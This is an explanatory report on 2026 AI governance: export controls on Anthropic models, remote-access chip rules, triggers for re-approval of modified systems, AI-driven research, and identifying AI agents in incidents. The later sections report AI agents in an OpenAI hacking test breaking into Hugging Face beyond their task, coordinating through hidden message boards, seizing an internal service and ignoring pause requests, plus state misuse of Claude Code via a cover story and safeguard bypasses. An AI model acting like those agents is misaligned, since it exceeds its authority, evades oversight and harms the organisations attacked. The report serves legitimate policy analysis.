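Commerce relied on two legal grounds, according to a Mayer Brown commentary on Mondaq. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence for any covered item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

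On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that safeguards were sufficient "to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5.

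Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick confirmed this to the press, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 had been unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about weaknesses.

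### Whether use of a hosted model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible targets of such an order, which the law treats differently: the weights, the model's dangerous outputs and any access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case. They are software or technology in the ordinary sense, and anyone who has them can run the model, so sending them to Singapore would be an export. Letting a foreign employee in California copy them would probably be a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so an order covering only the weights would leave the public service running. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

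Some outputs could also count as controlled exports. If a model tells a foreign user how to make a controlled missile part, the reply may be controlled technology, and it has clearly crossed the border. Just Security has noted that current models can probably produce such information, which controls on weights would not stop. This theory could justify requiring a licence for particular kinds of reply, but it does not easily justify banning all replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's first letter did not mention outputs or name any controlled items that the models would help someone make.

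The letter restricted the models themselves and treated using them as a release, which is the least settled theory. When a user in Singapore queries a model in Virginia, for example, the user receives an answer but the model stays in Virginia. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS added in a 2016 rule that potential access alone does not release technology, because nothing has yet been revealed.

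The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If distillation can extract much of what makes a model valuable, access to the model is nearly as useful as having the model itself. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer executes. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and incompletely, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison weakens the government's argument about foreigners inside the country, but it applies less to users abroad, because sending object code across the border is itself an export.

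In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, but the Senate never agreed to it. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

Whether a model is an "item" is a separate question. Mayer Brown says that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations use the word "models" in defining technology, but that wording dates from at least 1996 and plainly referred to something else. Commerce can answer that a model consists of weights and code, which are items whatever the combination is called, and that section 744.22(b) applies to any covered item, listed or not. That seems right, but it leaves the difficulty that the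 weights and code were never sent abroad.

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was published and therefore exempt. Harvard Law Review finds this argument plausible. The argument looks weak for a hosted model, since the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy or pass it on.

The order's geographical reach is harder to defend than either theory. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in specified countries, but Lutnick's letter applied equally to a Canadian law clerk and a Russian officer. Commerce might argue that any foreign access creates a risk of diversion if nobody can tell such users apart online. By that argument, a rule about a few countries would cover the whole world whenever a company failed to check its customers' identities. Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but they would not have been a simple substitute because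 Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

The courts may never settle these points, since Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion LegalTech sued.

### A fast order without a general rule

The best argument for what Commerce did is the need for speed. A normal rule takes months of drafting and public comment, while a weakness in a widely used model can spread in hours. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the weakness gave users something close to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused officials' earlier request to repair it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five companies besides Amazon found a workaround that gave access to the full abilities of the more capable model.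 If that account is right, an official who waited for a formal rule would have been negligent. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts the legal theory, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic disputes the facts. It called the weakness narrow and said that eight other models, some much less capable, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and no published independent test settles it. Models of this kind pose a real cyber risk, but the extra risk from this weakness remains unproven.

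The order was also an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard. An American criminal could have exploited the same weakness, and the order did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans. It closed the gap only because the company could not sort its users by nationality and so shut everyone out, including people who use such models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A better filter that applies to all users, whatever their nationality, eventually solved the problem officials had described.

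Secrecy made matters worse, because lawyers had to guess at the letter's legal basis for four days, until Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. Other developers with a similar weakness could not know whether they would be next. The government also treated OpenAI more gently. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. There may have been good reasons for the difference, such as OpenAI's willingness to agree, but no published rule explained it. Many observers suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that the government had reviewed Anthropic's model before launch and then disabled it with a tool designed for foreign adversaries. Because all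 software has flaws, R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* is right to ask whether officials now have a kill switch for any laboratory whenever someone reports one.

There were less drastic ways to act quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and temporarily add models with those features to the control list. Every developer could then read the same entry. Choosing the features is the hard part. Anthropic has proposed scoring a weakness by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A regulator could adapt those criteria, but it should not let a company score its own product.

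Rozenshtein thinks Congress must decide whether advanced models need licences, and under what standards and procedure. Until it does, Commerce will still be tempted to use "is-informed" letters in an emergency. These letters would be easier to defend if each one lapsed after a few weeks unless Commerce published its reasons and applied the same requirement to comparable models.

### Following chips after delivery

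In November 2026 BIS returned to regulating hardware. American rules already limited the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country. BIS (2026) said that its new rule would stop companies from using such arrangements to get round the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, which took effect on 19 November, also removed the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights.

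Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives this as about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With the TPP of an H100 rounded to 16,000, the division is:

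12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The more exact figure of 15,840 gives about 758. The Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send a single buyer up to 26,900,000 units, more than twice as much, under an exception for small orders.

Suppose a data centre in Norway lawfully bought 2,000 H100s last year. It rents 600 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. This gives the subsidiary about 9.5 million units of capacity, and no licence is needed. In the spring the subsidiary rents another 200 at a second site, which the operator runs as one system with the first. BIS adds up capacity across linked sites, so the total is now about 12.7 million units and the operator needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved or changed. National Law Review (2026) notes that the rule can apply to hardware already installed abroad when its use changes. For sales made without a licence from now on, the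 supplier must warn the buyer of this in advance.

BIS expects data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers. If a foreign centre cannot or will not disclose this, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when the direct customer is working for someone else, such as a Norwegian company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese client. Centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

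The new rule is open to some of the same legal objections as the June letter. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. But the rule has a stronger legal basis than the letter because chips are listed items, they physically left the United States, and BIS has long restricted how buyers may use such goods. The rule is weakest where it treats a new rental contract as a "transfer", even though the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner.

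For adaptive systems, this approach has clear advantages over a list of models. Officials do not have to predict what a model will be able to do, and the duty continues after the sale, when much of the change happens. Officials can also use a licence to set further conditions on use. Because the rule is public, a company can work out its position from a simple calculation and a list of its customers.

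However, the rule applies only to work that is for a restricted company and uses enough chips. An AI system can become more dangerous without a change in customer or computing power. For example, the Norwegian centre would need no licence if a permitted customer gave its agent new tools and instructions for attacking power grids.

A restricted company can also do a lot with a small amount of computing power. Running 750 H100s for a year at 40% of their maximum speed would yield about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, training a model up to the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years, so having so few chips does hinder anyone who wants to build a leading model from scratch. But the company could instead use those operations to adapt a published model or run many copies of an agent, and it might do both without coming near the threshold. Efficiency gains from AI-assisted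 research would let it do more each year with the same chips.

The exception for recommendation systems raises a similar difficulty. A data centre operator needs no licence if restricted companies use its chips only for software that ranks or suggests products and content, such as the recommendations on a shopping site. The software must be designed and used exclusively for that purpose and must not be designed to generate new content. Those conditions suit a single-purpose program. A company that replaced the program with a general-purpose model would lose the exception, but the operator might not find out, because the same customer would still be using the same number of chips.

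The rule also appears to apply only to chips that go abroad, not to those in the United States. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a licence requirement that covers computing power used to train models as well as to supply them to restricted companies. But a Chinese company that sent questions to a model in Virginia would not be using exported chips. Whether its subscription needed a licence would depend on whether using a hosted model is an export, which the November rule does not settle.

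## Deciding when a changed system needs new approval

Weapons reviewers, defence buyers and export officials must decide which changes are large enough to reopen an earlier decision. Civilian regulators have more practice at this because manufacturers have always altered products after approval. They usually name an event, called a trigger, that obliges someone to report, test or seek approval. A useful trigger is closely tied to the danger, and an outsider can check whether it has happened. Triggers that meet both conditions are hard to find for general-purpose models.

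### Five possible triggers

A regulator could tie a duty to a model's release, its training compute (the number of calculations used to train it), a measured capability, a change that someone must declare, or the developer's internal use of the model.

Three events show how these triggers differ. The defence ministry from the earlier examples fine-tunes its spare-parts agent on its own records. Its staff then connect the agent to software that flies drones. Meanwhile, the developer uses the same model to plan and run experiments for its successor.

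| Trigger | The ministry fine-tunes the agent | The ministry adds drone software | The model helps to train its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Missed, unless the ministry supplies the result to others | Missed | Missed until the successor goes on sale |
| Training compute | Caught only if the fine-tune is very large | Missed, because no training takes place | Counts the successor's training, whoever designed it |
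| Measured capability | Caught if someone repeats the test | Caught if the test includes the new tool | Caught if the test covers research ability |
| Declared change | Caught if the ministry has a duty to declare it | Caught if that duty covers tools | Caught only if the duty covers how the developer works |
| Internal use | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Release is the easiest trigger for new approval to observe, but it comes too late for anything that happens on the developer's premises. An accountant could check how much compute was used, though that figure reveals little about the system's tools. A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger, but it is expensive to repeat after every change. A duty to declare changes depends on the person making a change knowing that it matters. A trigger based on internal use covers self-improvement directly, but outsiders cannot see that use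 without the company's help. Most lawmakers therefore combine several triggers.

### Substantial modification and planned changes

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, 2025), starts from what people use a system for. It is phasing in strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing asylum claims. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must first assess whether the system meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

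The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements it covered, or if it alters the purpose that the provider assessed.

Because the Act's rules depend partly on a system's purpose, they can cover changes that don't alter the model's weights. If an office starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties, even if its staff only wrote a new paragraph of instructions. Adding a tool may not count, because it matters only if it affects the system's compliance or purpose.

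Because a system that learns while in use would otherwise need a new assessment after almost every change, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this exemption for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. For AI software, the agency expects the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

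Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner, but it can release a new version to hospitals at once only if that version finds at least 950 of the strokes in a set of 1,000 scans that each show one. If the company retrains the software to look for tumours, it needs a new application, however well the software performs, because doctors would be using it for something else.

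The FDA examines the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the AI Act lets many providers assess their own high-risk systems. The American scheme is the better model for defence because the buyer can see the plan and refuse parts of it. The ministry could allow its agent to retrain on new stock records and connect to more warehouses if it passes fixed tests, and leave drone software out of the plan.

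Both schemes depend on knowing the system's job and being able to describe the next change. They suit the stroke detector and, with some effort, the spare-parts agent, but not a successor model that an AI system is still designing.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, since they have no single purpose to assess. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

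The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model as a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, an "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the compute that trained the original.

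Suppose a developer trained its model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and an engineering company fine-tunes it on maintenance records with 3 × 10²³. The threshold is:

6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

The company has used 0.5% of the original compute, far below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 750 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed for more than two years.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that cannot know or estimate the figure must set the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ for other models. For the engineering company, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A fine-tune of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would make it a provider, even though that is only 8% of the original compute. If the developer disclosed the true figure,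 the same fine-tune would fall below the threshold.

For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a company whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, including notification.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, however, that anything the original developer does to the model after its main training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The developer therefore does not have to start again with every update, though its duties about systemic risk continue throughout. But the Commission cannot rely on the one-third rule to learn of an important update from the company most able to make one.

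The threshold is deliberately high. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But even a small fine-tune can seriously weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

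It is uncertain whether the European Commission's guidelines would cover such a small modification. If the one-third compute threshold is only an indication, the Commission could still find that a fine-tune that used little compute had changed the systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests otherwise. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. A cautious lawyer would record why a small modification does not change the risks, and would not rely on the threshold alone.

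### One model for civilians and soldiers

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

Most general-purpose models do not serve defence purposes exclusively. Suppose a developer sells the same model to hospitals and the ministry. The Act's introductory recitals put a system sold for both civilian and military purposes within its scope, so the developer must comply. The ministry's use of its own copy for defence remains outside the Act. If the ministry later lends its agent to the border police to help assess visa applications, the Act covers that use because the purpose is no longer exclusively defence.

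The ministry benefits from this arrangement because the developer has to test and document the model for its civilian customers, and the ministry can ask for the results. But civilian tests will not cover target recognition or a version with looser safeguards, and nobody has to report the ministry's fine-tunes to an EU regulator. Whether those changes need new approval depends on weapons law, procurement contracts and any national rules.

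A developer may instead build a separate version for defence, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A system sold only for defence is outside the Act. It is less clear whether a model sold only for defence is too, because the exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A court would probably still be reluctant to let the Commission inspect such a model. After a few years of separate updates, the two versions may also differ so much that tests of the civilian model would be weak evidence about the military one.

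### How far AI systems build their successors

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

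Those findings are compatible. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude finished its part instantly, the company would still need 74% of the original time, so it would work about 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, AI would have to speed up much of the remaining work too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part.

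OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This claim can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, because it concerns the kind of task a system can do, while Anthropic's concerns a share of all the work.

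All these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a reason why outsiders cannot easily produce their own. Public tests show what a model can do, such as rerunning the code behind a published paper to confirm its results, but not how much the model speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the company.

Evidence from inside a company has its own weaknesses. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic that covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warned that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also criticised the report's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A law that applied only once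 a company had fully automated its research might therefore take effect too late.

### Laws that reach inside the company

Lawmakers and officials have tried several ways to oversee AI models before release or during internal use, but few of the resulting measures can stop a company from using a model.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use; report on new or substantially modified models at release; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | The developer decides what "substantially modified" means |
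| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar, with safety incidents reported within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No approval needed before internal use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar, with independent audits | State attorney general | Auditors mainly check the developer against its own framework |
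| Executive Order 14409 | A classified score on cyber tests | None; developers may offer access before release | Nobody | Does not test research ability |
| White House accord | Training and deploying frontier models | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | No agreed test |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | None; Congress set the dates | Pentagon leaders study more advanced AI and report to Congress | Congress, through oversight | Binds no developer |
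| ControlAI's draft UK bill | Pursuing automated AI research with "material autonomy" | A ban | Criminal courts | An unclear line between assistance and autonomy |

California's law uses compute, including compute from later fine-tuning, to decide which developers it covers, and adds other triggers for particular duties. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but "deploy" means making the model available to someone outside the company. For models that stay inside, the state relies on summaries that large developers send every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Claude's share of research leadership went from under 1% to 26% in six months, so quarterly summaries might have shown officials the change at two points. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, which limits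 the law's use as a check on military AI.

**The federal testing scheme.** Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was signed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask about a model still in development and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A company that kept a model for its own use would never reach the 30-day period. The order also says that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence.

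The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

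Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's published criteria. The government can change a classified threshold as models improve without new legislation, but a developer cannot work out for itself whether a new set of tools would take its model over it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing the threshold and keeping the tests secret, as export officials did when they published key lengths for encryption software. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy because the scheme mainly gives the government a head start on cyber attack and defence. This is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker one for hiding the score that brings a model into the scheme.

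The president and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers more of what happens inside a company than the executive order does, because the signatories promise to monitor their models "during training and deployment". They also accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

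Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Nobody can fine a company that misses these dates. But Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary promises can shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

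Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee in section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The committee is led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It must propose policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including how the Pentagon should evaluate and govern them, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. The committee could recommend that the Pentagon ask suppliers how much of a model's development AI systems carried out, but it cannot require suppliers to answer.

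A House bill may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for self-improvement with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

The most drastic proposal is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The bill would make it a crime to intentionally pursue automated AI research. Individuals could receive life sentences, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill would also bind the Crown, so British defence and intelligence agencies would have no exemption like the one in the AI Act.

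The offence depends on "material autonomy", which means that the AI system determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. The bill does not specify how carefully that person must review them. Its definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such wording. A company could therefore argue that it stayed within the law even if a manager approved every proposal without reading it.

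### Would these triggers catch ordinary engineering?

Developers can fairly object that AI already helps with almost everything they do. If Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, a duty that applied whenever AI helped build a model would cover typo fixes as well as new training methods. For more than a decade, engineers have also used software to search for good training settings, and few people would call that self-improvement.

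A rule that required too many assessments would waste a lot of staff time. If a company made 500 AI-assisted changes a week and each needed a two-hour assessment, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working full time. Most of them would find nothing, and they would soon start approving changes without reading them. Recording each change automatically would take very little work by comparison.

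A trigger based on who makes the decisions avoids much of this. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to try 200 training settings overnight and keep the best. The engineer chose the method, so even the British draft would probably not apply. If the agent invents a new training method and starts using it before anyone reads the proposal, the draft probably would apply. It is harder to decide when an engineer tells an agent to "make training cheaper" and reads a summary every morning. A regulator could reasonably ask for a report on that arrangement, but a life sentence should depend on a much clearer rule.

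The EU's one-third rule exempts almost all ordinary engineering, but it also exempts changes that use little compute and may be dangerous. The objection is strong against any rule that requires approval for every change, but much weaker against requirements to keep records and run periodic tests. The largest developers already measure how much of their research is done by AI, and most of the accord's signatories build such models.

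A workable rule could require companies to log all changes and run new tests when a change affects the system's purpose, tools or safeguards. It could require outside review once agents start to choose and run experiments without prior approval. A scheduled review, perhaps every six months, would catch small changes that had accumulated unnoticed. Auditors would also need access to the company's raw records of who decided what, because a company that rates the autonomy of its own systems could otherwise avoid outside review by changing how it measures autonomy.

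## Finding out which system acted and who ran it

The records that companies keep about their models become evidence when something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital finds that an intruder has copied its files, and its technicians suspect an AI agent because the intruder worked so fast. Before a lawyer can say who is responsible, an investigator has to answer five factual questions:

1. Which model did the agent use, and in which version?
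2. Which running copies of that model took part?
3. Whose accounts and computers did they use?
4. What instructions did they have, and from whom?
5. What did the people involved know at each point?

Identification means finding out which system acted and who ran it. Attribution is a separate legal step, in which a government or court treats the conduct as the act of a particular state. An investigator may trace an agent to a defence contractor's server and still not know whether anyone there wanted it to enter a hospital's network.

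### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. After noticing the activity in mid-September, the company banned the group's accounts and told the victims and the authorities. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

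Most of the five questions had fairly clear answers. Anthropic could see which model and accounts the group used and what the group typed. The operators had told Claude they worked for a security firm carrying out defensive tests, and people who invent a cover story usually know they lack permission.

The operators' identity was harder to establish. Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, but it published little of its evidence, so outsiders could not check the claim. A developer can read what a customer types, but a customer who signs up under a false name may leave few clues about who they work for.

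### The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In the next large case, the operator's identity was certain within days, and the difficult questions were about instructions and knowledge. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion on 16 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent system that ran the whole operation and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether that model ran on a developer's servers or was one that anyone could download.

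On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had entered Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the test instructions told each agent to attack an assigned target through one specified weakness. Nobody had told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Many recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task, but carried on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls such conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed".

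Other agents did direct them, however. The test agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and used it to hand out assignments. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have taken a message from another agent as an instruction. An investigator who read only the original test instructions would have missed the orders that many agents were following when they attacked Hugging Face.

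OpenAI identified itself as the operator partly by luck. On 17 July it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm alerted staff to unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, that activity had not contributed to the intrusion, and staff at first saw no connection. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

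Each of these clues is weak by itself, since another intruder could have stolen the same credentials or planted a misleading server name. Together with OpenAI's records of what its agents had done, they leave little doubt. But the match depended on an alarm about something else and on two companies being willing to share information.

Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April.

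### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's reports describe what its employees noticed and when. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test and to another improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began four days later.

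The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls this a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI's published account does not suggest that any employee knew of the Hugging Face intrusion before the company disclosed it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

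An investigator needs to establish who saw which alert and when, rather than what "OpenAI" knew. Whether the law may combine what several employees knew separately is a question of liability.

### Why the counts differ

Hugging Face's later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, refers to "an autonomous AI agent". Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents in the same attack because they treated each run as an agent. A run is one copy of a model working on one task with its own transcript. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of runs. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that joined the attack were among these 1,200.

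There were far fewer models than agents. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI's technical report also attributes the activity to these two models. The number of user accounts would be a poor guide to the number of agents, because many runs shared credentials and some created new accounts for themselves.

Copying makes it hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second run with the same task and a larger computing budget found the board. The first run sent its notes to the second, which continued the work and called the first its predecessor. An investigator could call this one agent that continued or two agents that cooperated. Resets add to the confusion because they could return a run to an earlier state of memory while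 the messages it had since posted stayed on the board.

The second run then organised much of the group's work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents. The group was not tightly run, although some agents called it a "swarm" or a "collective". Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

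Agents that share a model don't always behave alike. Of 533 agents that were using the board well before the attack, over 90% joined in, but a few dozen apparently did not.

The right count depends on its purpose. A victim who wants compensation mainly needs the company's name. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know which model to examine. Tracing who passed stolen credentials to whom requires examining the individual runs.

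### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* divides the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each act of an AI system to a human principal, the person or organisation behind it. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals.

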